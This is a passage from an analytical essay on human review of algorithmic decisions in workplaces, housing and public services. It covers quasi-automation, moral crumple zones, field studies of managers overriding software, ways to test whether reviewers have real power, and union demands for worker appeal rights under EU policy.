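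- *Adaptation.* A system should serve its operator. If she has to adapt to it, it is closer to quasi-automation.
- *Information.* She must have access to everything relevant to the decision.
- *Agency.* She needs the authority to change the decision, and she should actually change decisions regularly.

Most of Wagner's criteria match the conditions for a practical override, but he adds liability and adaptation. He does not list protection from an employer's reprisals, which the Polish clerks evidently lacked. He also gives no weights or thresholds, so it is unclear how a court should treat a moderator who has good training and excellent psychological support but only ten seconds per post.

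Wagner would apply the legal rules for full automation to quasi-automated systems. A company would then gain nothing from a powerless reviewer, and would have to choose between removing her and giving her enough time and training to do the job. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did something similar when it treated Uber's account closures as solely automated.

Green objects to the idea that reviewers should regularly disagree with software. He argues that if officials do not trust a program without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This is a fair criticism of Wagner's last criterion, but a record of overrides is still useful alongside an independent estimate of the software's error rate.

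### How a reviewer's presence can mislead

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, ask whether it matters that a human appears to be involved, apart from whether one really is. They distinguish four situations:

| | A human can influence the case | No human can influence the case |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
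| **The decision appears automated** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives from an older technology after losing its function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. In skeuomorphic humanity, the leftover feature may be a chatbot with a human manner or a real employee who cannot affect the outcome.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who refuses to register a car because the owner has proof of insurance on a phone rather than on paper. Because the owner is talking to a person, it seems that a good argument or a moving story might help, but the clerk has no authority to make exceptions. The owner has put effort into persuading someone who could not change the decision, and may never find out who could. Connecticut later began accepting digital insurance cards, which solved the problem for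 drivers without giving the clerk any more power.

A tenant or worker could lose more than a morning to a similar misunderstanding, because a person who complains to a powerless manager may believe the organisation has considered the case.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also argue that if voters think officials decide who receives a benefit, they have no occasion to debate whether software should. Once it emerges that software decides, there are two opposite remedies. The agency could admit that the process is automatic, as some laws require for chatbots. Or it could give the official real influence, which costs money and leads to disputes about who should intervene and at what stage. People can choose between these remedies only if they know how the system works now.

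Faux automation misdirects complaints in the opposite direction. Social media users who believe software removed their posts blame the software, when a poorly paid moderator may have made the decision. If the removal was a mistake, more automation might even have prevented it.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that the appearance of human involvement sometimes has value. Many people think a person should tell a patient that he is dying, even if a machine made the prognosis. By the same reasoning, an employer could have a person deliver and explain a decision she did not make. She would not mislead the worker if she told him that she could not change the decision and told him who could.

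They argue from concepts and examples and did not measure what affected people believe. A direct test would be to tell some people with the same adverse decision that a person reviewed it and others that software decided alone, then compare how many in each group appeal. If the first group appealed less even though the review had no effect on the outcome, the harm would be clear. That group might instead appeal more, because they think a person will listen.

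There is firmer evidence that human review reassures officials. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. The court allowed judges to consult the score in sentencing if they used their own discretion, and required a list of known concerns to accompany it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the sentencing judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and courts have no reason to use one that never does. The ruling shows that the court relied on human discretion to justify a tool it had doubts about, though it might have allowed the tool anyway.

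### How a reviewer's presence moves blame

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 is one of Elish's main examples. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they concluded there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

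Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged equipment where the accident began and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission described wider failings at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

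Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false match from facial recognition software. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, as did the police chief, who announced that the detective and his commanding officer had been disciplined. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the software, which the chief had said was wrong 96% of the time.

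Before an automated system fails, an organisation can prepare the defence that its staff were responsible for the decisions. The Austrian Public Employment Service promoted its software for profiling job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, the agency called the software's output merely a "second opinion" that staff had to review. Green complains that the agency can then claim credit for good results while its staff answer for bad ones.

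These cases show that blame can fall on the person nearest to the failure, but not how often this happens, because Elish chose well-known accidents that illustrate the pattern. Blame in the press is also different from legal liability. In many countries an employer must pay for harm that its employees cause at work, so a company may pay the damages while the employee loses her job.

The law provides clearer evidence that a reviewer's presence can shift responsibility. In the 2021 ruling on Uber's fraud checks, the drivers lost their claim to an explanation of the software because staff had been involved, and nobody had to blame the staff. Wagner traces such results to "binary liability", the assumption that either a human or a machine made the decision, when usually both contributed. Courts can prevent the shift by examining the reviewers' work, as the Amsterdam appeal judges later did.

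It might seem that holding a reviewer liable would at least make her more careful. In the calculation in the opening section, a penalty D for errors she lets through lowered the confidence she needed before overriding. This works only if she can tell wrong decisions from right ones. Suppose that 5% of decisions are wrong and she has no means of knowing which. Her confidence that any particular decision is wrong is then 0.05. With B = 10, L = 10 and c = 1, she overrides only if

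0.05 > 11 / (20 + D),

which means that D must exceed 200. Below that she overrides nothing. Above it she overrides everything, including the 95% of decisions that were right. The penalty has moved the cost of the errors to her without making her any better at finding them.

Wagner points to aviation as a field with a better approach. An EU regulation on reporting incidents in civil aviation calls for a "just culture", in which employers do not punish front-line staff for actions that match their experience and training. Gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. Under this approach, investigators can ask why the system allowed a mistake, and staff have less reason to hide what went wrong.

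### Whether better conditions would answer the critics

Defenders of review can reply that these criticisms apply to badly equipped reviewers, not to review itself. The Allegheny workers caught many errors under good conditions. Several critics would agree. Wagner wants reviewers to have more time and authority, and he thinks organisations would provide both if powerless reviewers no longer shielded them from liability.

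Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticize a way of reasoning that they call the MABA-MABA trap. They take no side on whether people or software should decide, partly because they disagree with one another about it. The trap's name comes from lists, first published in 1951, of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A lawmaker who thinks this way notices that software is consistent but rigid, adds a flexible human, and expects the strengths of both.

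Combining a person with software may instead produce the weaknesses of both. The reviewer can slow the software down, her biases can make its decisions less consistent, and its speed can leave her no time to consider the individual case. Crootof and colleagues note that she may also be absent. They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including its interface, staffing and training, and to specify the reviewer's role. They list nine possible roles, among them correcting errors, protecting dignity, providing accountability and adding friction. A reviewer whose job is to listen to a dismissed worker needs different powers from one who must spot a faulty sensor.

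Green is more pessimistic, and gives three reasons why better training and design may not be enough.

Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. This is a serious difficulty when the reviewer sees only the data that the software used, but much less serious when she has information that the software lacks. A clerk who hears about an obstacle missing from the Polish questionnaire can see that the category is wrong without being better than the program at forecasting unemployment.

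Green also argues that human oversight has no clear goal. Organisations use software to apply the same rules to everyone, then add a human reviewer to allow exceptions. If the reviewer is expected to do both, no one can say whether she is doing well. He is right about many of the policies he collected, but an organisation can reduce the conflict by stating in advance which grounds justify an override. It might allow overrides for factual errors or for hardship that the rule-makers did not foresee, and ask the reviewer to record which applied. Some conflict would remain, since reviewers may disagree about what counts as hardship.

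His remaining reason concerns systems that would be unjust even if they made no mistakes. Critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, and a reviewer who removed every false match would only make the system easier to defend. Likewise, at work, a reviewer who corrects every wrongly recorded pause does nothing about a quota that is too high for anyone to meet safely. Giving the reviewer more time, information and protection does not answer this objection, because her job is to judge individual cases, not whether the employer should use the system.

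Green's argument is therefore partly right. He has good grounds for reversing the burden of proof, because reviewers often missed errors in experiments. An organisation that relies on human review should have to show that its own reviewers can do the job. But the evidence does not establish that people cannot oversee software, and Green calls whether their oversight can be improved an open empirical question.

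### Green's proposal for institutional oversight

Green would replace general requirements for human oversight with a two-stage procedure that a government agency must complete before using software in important decisions.

In the first, the agency writes a report that justifies the software. Some uses would be banned outright, and Green mentions calls to ban facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is, judged by rigorous and transparent tests. Trustworthy software can decide most cases when the decision needs little discretion. People should decide without software when it is untrustworthy and the decision needs much discretion. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add software only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

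If people will work with the software, the agency must also test how well they perform together. It would start with quick, cheap laboratory tests on lay people, then test the professionals who would use the software. It could adopt the software only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could provide the planned oversight. After adoption, it would monitor how staff used the software, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

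The second stage is public approval. Green models it on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report to the City Council on any surveillance technology they want to use. The council discusses the report at a public meeting, then approves or rejects the proposal. Agency leaders would find it harder to blame a clerk when the software fails because they would have had to defend it in advance. Green would not give staff complete immunity, but he would consider whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to catch the error.

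Green designed this procedure for public bodies. A landlord or a warehouse company has no city council to approve its software, so a law would have to give that role to someone else, such as a regulator or the workers' representatives. The Platform Work Directive partly does this by involving representatives in regular evaluations, but these take place after the platform has started using the system.

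Laboratory tests also leave out one of the main obstacles to overruling software in practice, which is having to justify the decision to a manager. A clerk may therefore catch errors in an experiment that she would let pass at work. An organisation could supplement the experiment by placing invented cases with known errors among a reviewer's normal work and counting how many she corrects. If she corrected 10 out of 50, her true rate would probably lie between about 11% and 33%. She would have to be unable to tell the invented cases from real ones, and the organisation would have to promise not to punish her for the result, or she might reject sound decisions to be safe.

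## The view that overrides should be restricted, and what override rates show

A supervisor can also harm other workers by overriding the software, for example by replacing a fair shift schedule with one that gives her friends the easy hours. Some researchers would therefore limit what supervisors may change. Some employers intend to do so, including Amazon, which plans to enforce the recommendations of its warehouse staffing software, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*.

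### Reasons to restrict overrides

A supervisor may override software for reasons unrelated to any error it made. An instruction may be inconvenient, she may like one applicant more than another, or her bonus may depend on a target for her building. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on software that orders stock for shops, found that store managers delayed orders the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. According to *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, overrides can harm performance when managers face pressure from stakeholders or have badly designed incentives.

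Restricting overrides also makes treatment more consistent. Suppose two tenants each pay a week late for the first time, and the software charges both the same fee. If one tenant's property manager waives the fee and the other's does not, the outcome depends on the building, and perhaps on how well the tenant argues or whether the manager likes people of the tenant's background. The overseers Gaudeul studied used their discretion to discriminate even when the software was fair. But software can treat similar cases alike only in the respects it records, such as the obstacles to work on the Polish questionnaire's fixed list.

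Another reason to restrict overrides is that reviewers can undo a policy that elected officials or senior managers may be entitled to set. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the person who chooses the software from the people who review individual cases. Their main example is an employment service that decides which job seekers receive training. They prove that a policymaker who ignores what the reviewers will do can choose the wrong software, even when reviewers may change only a limited share of decisions.

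An invented example shows how much changing a small share of decisions can matter. Suppose the software awards 100 training places among 1,000 job seekers, and the policy reserves 50 of them for people who have been caring for relatives. Reviewers may change up to 5% of the 1,000 decisions, or 50. If they take places from 25 carers and give them to 25 other people, they stay within that limit but reduce the carers' share of places from a half to a quarter.

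The reviewers may be acting in good faith. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that reviewers may not know what the policy is meant to achieve, and that those responsible for different groups may fail to coordinate. They recommend explaining the aims to reviewers and defining their role clearly, which is milder than taking the decision away from them.

Overrides also make the software's accuracy hard to measure. Suppose screening software rejects 100 rental applicants because it predicts that they will fall behind on the rent, and a property manager accepts 40 of them anyway. If 36 of the 40 pay on time, the software may be wrong about most of the people it rejects, or the manager may have picked applicants with savings that were not in the software's data. The landlord never learns whether the other 60 would have paid on time. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

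If overrides were forbidden, the landlord would reject all 100 applicants the software turned down and still not learn how any of them would have done as tenants. The landlord would learn how good the software's acceptances are, but checking its rejections would require accepting some of the people it turns down, ideally chosen at random.

### What field studies found

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiters to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

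The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so similar workers hired with and without it could be compared. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because they paid for several weeks of training, and half of the jobs that had ended lasted 99 days or less.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, cases in which a recruiter hired an applicant while a better-rated one went without a job. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies to get an exception rate. Suppose a recruiter has five green applicants, five yellow ones and two vacancies. If she hires one of each, she puts one yellow ahead of four greens, making four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, so her exception rate is 40%. The average rate was 22% in data on 445 recruiters and about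 91,000 hires.

An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6–7% shorter stays. We would expect the opposite if recruiters made exceptions only when they knew something that the test had missed. Places with more exceptions also gained less from the test. Stays were about 25% longer with the test at the average exception rate, but only about 9% longer at one standard deviation above it.

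Some applicants whom recruiters passed over were hired by the same firm in a later month, so the length of their stays could be compared with that of the people hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that difference is too uncertain to mean much. The exceptions did not seem to bring in faster workers either. Among 62,427 workers with records of output per hour, a higher exception rate was not associated with a sizeable gain in output.

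The study did not assign discretion to recruiters at random, and its data did not include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined an offer would appear to have overruled the test. The result held among recruiters who had at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation. The recruiters also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that discretion may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

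Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) used random assignment to measure the effect of overrides in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. A car parts retailer used software that recommended removing products from particular stores, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants in the rest. On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

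However, the merchants increased profits on products whose sales were still growing, and their losses came from products with mature or declining sales. This is probably because past sales are a poor guide to a product that is just catching on, so a merchant's knowledge of the market adds more. In other research on retailers, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that overrides can improve forecasts when historical data are scarce or conditions uncertain. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes managers who were somewhat more likely to override stocking recommendations for parts with volatile demand, and who made better decisions when they did. A retailer that allowed overrides only for new or volatile products would keep most of these gains, which a total ban would eliminate.

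Overrides can also reveal what is wrong with the software. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packers in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Software told the packers which box to use and how to pack it. They deviated from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box, and this made packing slower. Sometimes the packers had found a better solution, and sometimes they could not follow the instructions exactly or did not want to.

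The researchers built a program that predicted which packages were likely to end up in a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance rather than trying to enforce the original ones. For two weeks in 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. Sun and colleagues report that the experiment involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages the program singled out, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Olin Blog's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* puts the possible saving at more than $2.6 million a year, although larger boxes may cost more.

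The experiment changed the software but not the packers' freedom to switch boxes, so it cannot show what a ban on switching would have done. A ban might have made some packages take even longer to pack, because packers would have had to force awkward items into boxes that were too small.

Later research suggests that averages hide large differences between supervisors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied judges in an American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. The study required new methods because researchers cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% beat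 it on both accuracy and fairness.

An organisation could therefore restrict only the supervisors who override badly, provided it had enough data to identify them. It could also restrict particular overrides. At Zalando, an online fashion retailer where algorithms set most prices, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments covering about 700,000 products. Some of the managers' price changes helped the company and some harmed it. The company could predict the quality of a change well enough to block bad ones before they took effect.

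A simpler restriction is a cap on the number of overrides, which encourages a supervisor to save them for the clearest errors. A cap is risky because software does not fail at a steady rate. If a property manager may override 3% of 1,000 decisions and a fault like the one in Allegheny County makes 200 of them wrong, she can correct only 30, even if she finds all 200. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe an automatic pricing failure that listed thousands of products for £0.01 each and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A cap set for an ordinary week would have prevented sellers from correcting most of those prices.

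### What measures of profit leave out

Apart from the research on judges, these studies mostly measured what the employer gained or lost. The choice of measure can mislead even a business. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, another large field experiment, found that better forecasts do not necessarily mean higher profits. An employer's profit is an even weaker measure of whether someone has been wronged than forecast quality is of profit.

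Suppose rent-setting software recommends raising the rent by $200 a month for a tenant who has just lost her job, and the property manager reduces the increase to $50. If the tenant would have paid the full increase by going without other things, the override costs the landlord $150 a month, and a study of profits would count it as a mistake. Likewise, a shift manager who cancels an unjustified warning may save the company nothing, because the worker would have stayed anyway.

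Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment involved car parts, which have no interests, so the losses it found are little evidence of how supervisors treat people. The hiring study is more relevant than its measure suggests, because every exception also affected an applicant with a better rating who was passed over. If the recruiter acted out of favouritism, that applicant has a complaint even if the firm lost nothing.

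One compromise would let supervisors spare people a penalty but not impose one. A shift manager could cancel a warning the software had issued but could not add one of her own. This would suit late fees, warnings and dismissals. It would not work when several people want the same flat or job, because accepting one means rejecting the others.

The field studies therefore support restrictions mainly where the software predicts something the organisation can later check and the affected person cares about the same result. They give much less reason to stop a supervisor from correcting a false record or responding to hardship. A study of those cases would first have to establish which decisions were wrong from the affected person's point of view.

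### What an override rate can show

Even a perfectly measured override rate does not show whether a supervisor makes decisions better or worse. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are wrong. One supervisor studies the cases and overrides 30, of which 25 were wrong. Another overrides 30 at random. Since 5% of decisions are wrong, she can expect to hit 1.5 errors and 28.5 sound decisions. If overriding a wrong decision always corrects it and overriding a sound one always spoils it, the results are as follows:

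| | Careful supervisor | Random supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors corrected | 25 | about 1.5 |
| Sound decisions spoiled | 5 | about 28.5 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 30 | about 77 |

Without either supervisor, there would have been 50 wrong decisions. The first removes 20 of them and the second adds 27.

In general, if E is the number of wrong decisions at the start, h the number of errors corrected and w the number of sound decisions spoiled, the number of wrong decisions at the end is

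E − h + w.

The supervisor reduces the total only if h is greater than w, so more than half of her overrides must be right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly argues that oversight should reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the software.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often are not. An unjustified dismissal may do ten times as much harm as keeping on someone who should have been dismissed. Suppose all 50 errors are unjustified dismissals, and a supervisor overrides 30 decisions but is right in only 6 cases. Errors rise from 50 to 68. But if each unjustified dismissal counts as 10 units of harm and each mistaken reprieve as 1, the harm falls from 500 to 464. With these weights, a supervisor does more good than harm if more than 1 in 11 of her overrides is right. An employer that counted only errors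 would conclude that she should lose her discretion, even though workers as a group are safer when she has it.

An override rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that the supervisor is powerless, and the rate alone cannot show which, as the Polish figures showed. The acceptance rates of RealPage's rent-setting software are ambiguous for the same reason. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That claim is too strong when the error rate is very low or the operator has seen few cases, as the earlier example of fraud flags showed.

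High override rates are just as hard to interpret. In Hoffman and colleagues' model of hiring, a recruiter makes more exceptions if she is biased, but also if she has better private information about the applicants. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, because a high rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight.

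### Tests that tell a good system from a powerless supervisor

Suppose a supervisor overrides almost nothing. Her employer says the software is excellent, and the workers say she has no power to disagree with it. Four tests would help to settle the matter:

| Test | Likely result if the software is excellent and she can override it | Likely result if she is powerless |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | She corrects most of them | She lets most of them through |
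| Blind second decisions | Other reviewers rarely find errors in what she approved | They find many |
| Time per review | Long enough for a proper check | Often too short for one |
| Lower penalties for mistaken overrides | Her override rate hardly changes | She makes more overrides, many of them correct, if penalties were the obstacle |

#### Planted errors

Planting errors among the decisions that reviewers check gives a known number of errors to catch, which an override rate lacks. But *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that such tests can overstate how well reviewers detect real errors. Invented errors may be more obvious than natural ones. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so a test in which every fifth case is wrong would make a supervisor look more alert than she is at work.

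A realistic test therefore takes time. If the employer plants errors in 1% of cases, a supervisor has to review 5,000 cases to see 50 errors. At 48 proper checks a shift, the figure from the opening section, that takes about 104 shifts. The employer could get an answer sooner by pooling several supervisors' results, but would learn less about each one.

Catching a planted error that is visible in the file does not show that the supervisor would discover a mistake she could find only by calling the tenant. The employer also has to intercept any planted decision she approves, so that nobody loses a shift or a home because of the test.

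#### Blind second decisions

In a blind second decision, another qualified person decides the same case without seeing the software's output or the first supervisor's answer. The sample has to include cases the first supervisor approved, because any errors she missed will be among them. When the two disagree, a third person has to look at the evidence, since the second reviewer may be wrong.

A supervisor can also make a blind decision herself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form an independent judgement before they see the automated recommendation, and that they give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it.

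Recording a supervisor's judgement before she sees the software's recommendation helps to show why she rarely overrides it. Suppose her first judgement differs from the software's in 60 of 1,000 cases, but she overrides only 5 and defers to the software in the other 55. If independent reviewers find that her first judgement was right in 40 of those 55, she knew enough to catch 40 errors but something else stopped her, such as automation bias or fear of her manager. If she was right in only 5, deferring was usually sensible. The employer should keep her first judgements from her manager; otherwise she may write down what she expects the software to recommend.

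Employers that want to restrict overrides should have to pass a similar test. *Counting the Bandages* suggests that anyone who claims a kind of task needs no review should divide 3 by the highest error rate they would accept without review, then audit that many cases and find no errors. A landlord who would accept an error rate of 1% would need about 300 audited decisions in a row without an error. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The landlord should have this evidence before switching on auto-accept, and should collect it again after any major change to the software.

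#### Time per review

Review times are easy to collect because most systems already log them. If reading a tenant's file takes at least six minutes and the median approval took 40 seconds, reviewers cannot have read the file for at least half of the approvals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would compare the median review time with the time available per decision and also look at the length of the queue.

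Long reviews prove much less, because a supervisor may leave a file open while she answers the telephone, or read it carefully and then approve a decision she is afraid to change. If the employer sets a minimum review time, supervisors can meet it by waiting, so the logged time no longer measures how long they spent reading.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. If a supervisor restored pay for 20 shifts but only 12 payments reached the workers, she lacked effective authority in the other eight cases, no matter how long she spent on them.

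#### A change in penalties

Fear of punishment is hard to observe because a supervisor who fears her manager may also be afraid to tell a researcher. An employer can test for it by changing the punishment. In the opening calculation, reducing the loss from a mistaken override from 40 to 10 lowered the confidence she needed to override from 0.82 to 0.55. She should then begin to override cases in which her confidence lies between those figures. If her confidence is well founded, between 55% and 82% of these additional overrides should be correct, whereas few will be correct if she starts overriding at random.

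A natural experiment in Kentucky suggests that personal consequences can influence decisions in this way. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied judges who set bail. Before June 2011, they saw a risk score without a recommendation, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). After that, they also saw a recommendation when the score was below a cut-off. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with the idea that a recommendation makes the consequences of a mistake less serious for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant causes trouble. But Kentucky did not change any formal penalty, and the judges may also have treated the recommendations as guidance on how to read the scores.

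An employer could test this more directly by lowering the penalty at half of its depots first and comparing them with the rest. Without a comparison, it might mistake the effect of a software update for the effect of the new policy. If nothing changes, the penalty may not have been the obstacle, or supervisors may not believe it has been lowered. Planted errors would help explain the result, since a supervisor who still misses most of them probably lacks time or information.

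#### Errors that come to light later

Organisations can also learn from errors they discover after a review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether people found each defect in AI-generated work during review or only afterwards. A landlord could similarly record wrong decisions that tenants report after a property manager has approved them. This takes little effort but misses errors that nobody reports. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not object because they do not know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. A tenant who needs her lease renewed has good reason for that fear, so a landlord may receive few complaints because the software is accurate or because tenants are afraid to complain.

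## The view that the people affected need power of their own

A property manager may have the time, the records and the permission to override the landlord's software, but she still works for the landlord. If correcting a decision costs the landlord money, she has a reason to leave it alone, and the tenant has no power over her. Trade unions, tenant organisations and some labour lawyers therefore want the people affected by errors to have some of the power to check decisions. In Hirschman's terms, people who cannot leave an organisation ("exit") need a "voice" that it has to answer.

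Most people who hold this view would keep the supervisor's override and add powers for the people affected. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2022) called for an EU law that would protect managers who depart from the software's result and let workers check and revise its decisions. It argued that a worker's individual consent cannot justify such software, because the employer has so much more power, and that employers should need a collective agreement instead.

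### What "human in command" means

European unions often express this demand as "human in command". The phrase appears in a 2017 opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU and brings together employers, unions and other civil society groups. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, explained in a statement reprinted in Eurasia Review's *Artificial Intelligence* that people should have technical control of AI and also decide if, when and how to use it, and for which tasks. A human in command can correct a shift schedule, as a human in the loop can, and can also decide that software should not write schedules at all.

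The phrase "human in command" does not specify which human, so an employer who buys the software and can switch it off would seem to qualify. ETUC's *Resolution on the European strategies on artificial intelligence and data* (2020) asked for the related principle of human control to apply to both workers and managers. That year, ETUC and three employers' organisations signed an agreement covering all sectors of the economy, according to EU-OSHA's *Framework agreement on digitalisation*. The agreement (European Social Partners, 2020) has a chapter on guaranteeing that humans remain in control. Two years later, ETUC was still asking for a definition of "human in command". ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025) is more explicit and demands a right for workers and their representatives to "challenge and overturn" decisions.

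The EESC adopted an opinion on "pro-worker" AI by 142 votes to 103, without the support of its Employers' Group, but the group's counter-opinion, EESC (2025), also states that AI must always follow the human-in-command principle. Stefano Mallia, the group's president, argued in BIA's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion* that the EU already had a comprehensive set of laws and should enforce them. The two sides therefore agree on the principle but disagree on whether workers need new rights to put it into practice.

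In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on software that manages workers. The vote was 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament confirms call for new European directive governing algorithmic management*. The recommendations in the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) are not binding, and they give workers less than the unions want:

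| | ETUC, 2022 and 2025 | European Parliament, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Introducing a system** | Employer needs a collective agreement | Employer must consult workers' representatives |
| **Disputing a decision** | Workers can revise or overturn it | Workers can obtain an explanation and request a review |
| **Reviewers** | Independent review and complaints procedures | People the employer designates, with authority to override |
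| **Protection from reprisal** | Managers who depart from the software's result | Workers who use their rights |

On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) reported in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that in early December the European Commission might adopt its proposed Quality Jobs Act, which includes a chapter on software that manages workers. They want the act to guarantee independent human review and to keep employers responsible for software they buy.

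### Notice, appeal and suspension

A worker who learns that software is about to dock her pay can point out, before she loses any money, that her scanner was broken. To do so, she needs to know what the software recorded and which rule it applied. The Parliament's recommendations require written information about a system before it substantially changes working conditions, but they allow an individual decision to be explained afterwards, "in reasonable time". Employers seem to overestimate how well they inform people. In survey results that the Parliament cites, more than half of employers and managers said they had told staff about digital technologies at work, but fewer than half of people in employment said anyone had told them. Only 18% had received a detailed explanation.

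An appeal adds little if it goes back to the same chain of command, or to more software. Tribune's *When the Algorithm Is Your Boss*, a campaigning article from early 2022, describes how American drivers who delivered parcels through the Amazon Flex app could appeal against a dismissal. They had ten days to do so, an automated system handled the appeal, and they could not work in the meantime. Taking the dispute on to arbitration cost $200. Tribune writes that drivers usually lost their appeals but gives no figures.

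A fee like this determines which errors are worth disputing. Leaving aside the time it takes, arbitration is worthwhile only if the amount at stake multiplied by the driver's chance of winning exceeds $200. A driver with $2,000 at stake needs a chance of more than 10%, while a driver with $50 at stake would lose money even if certain to win, unless the winner gets the fee back.

An arbitrator, a tribunal or a panel with equal numbers from the union and the employer has less reason than a manager to defend the employer's decision. But outsiders know less about the workplace, so they need access to the software's records and the power to question the people involved. Tribune reports that UNI Global, an international union federation, wants agreements that require employers to record what the software decided, when and why.

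Suspending a decision until the appeal ends changes who pays for the delay. Suppose a worker earns €600 a week and an appeal takes five weeks. If her dismissal takes effect at once, she goes without €3,000 during the appeal, even if she wins and the employer repays her later. If the dismissal is suspended, the employer keeps paying her, so it has a reason to settle the case quickly. If her working might endanger others, the employer could send her home on full pay.

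German law gives employees limited power over dismissals through the works council, a body they elect to represent them. An employer must hear the council before dismissing anyone. If the council objects in time to an ordinary dismissal on one of the grounds the law lists, such as a suitable vacancy elsewhere in the company, an employee who sues can usually keep working until the case ends. An error in the software's records is not itself one of those grounds.

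### Bargaining and works councils

An appeal deals with one decision, but workers may object to the rules behind the decisions, such as an unsafe quota. Privacy law does not settle these disputes. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out, an employer can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets. A union that bargains over the software's settings could demand a lower quota, a limit on how quickly warnings add up to a dismissal, or a ban on automated warnings while the scanners are faulty.

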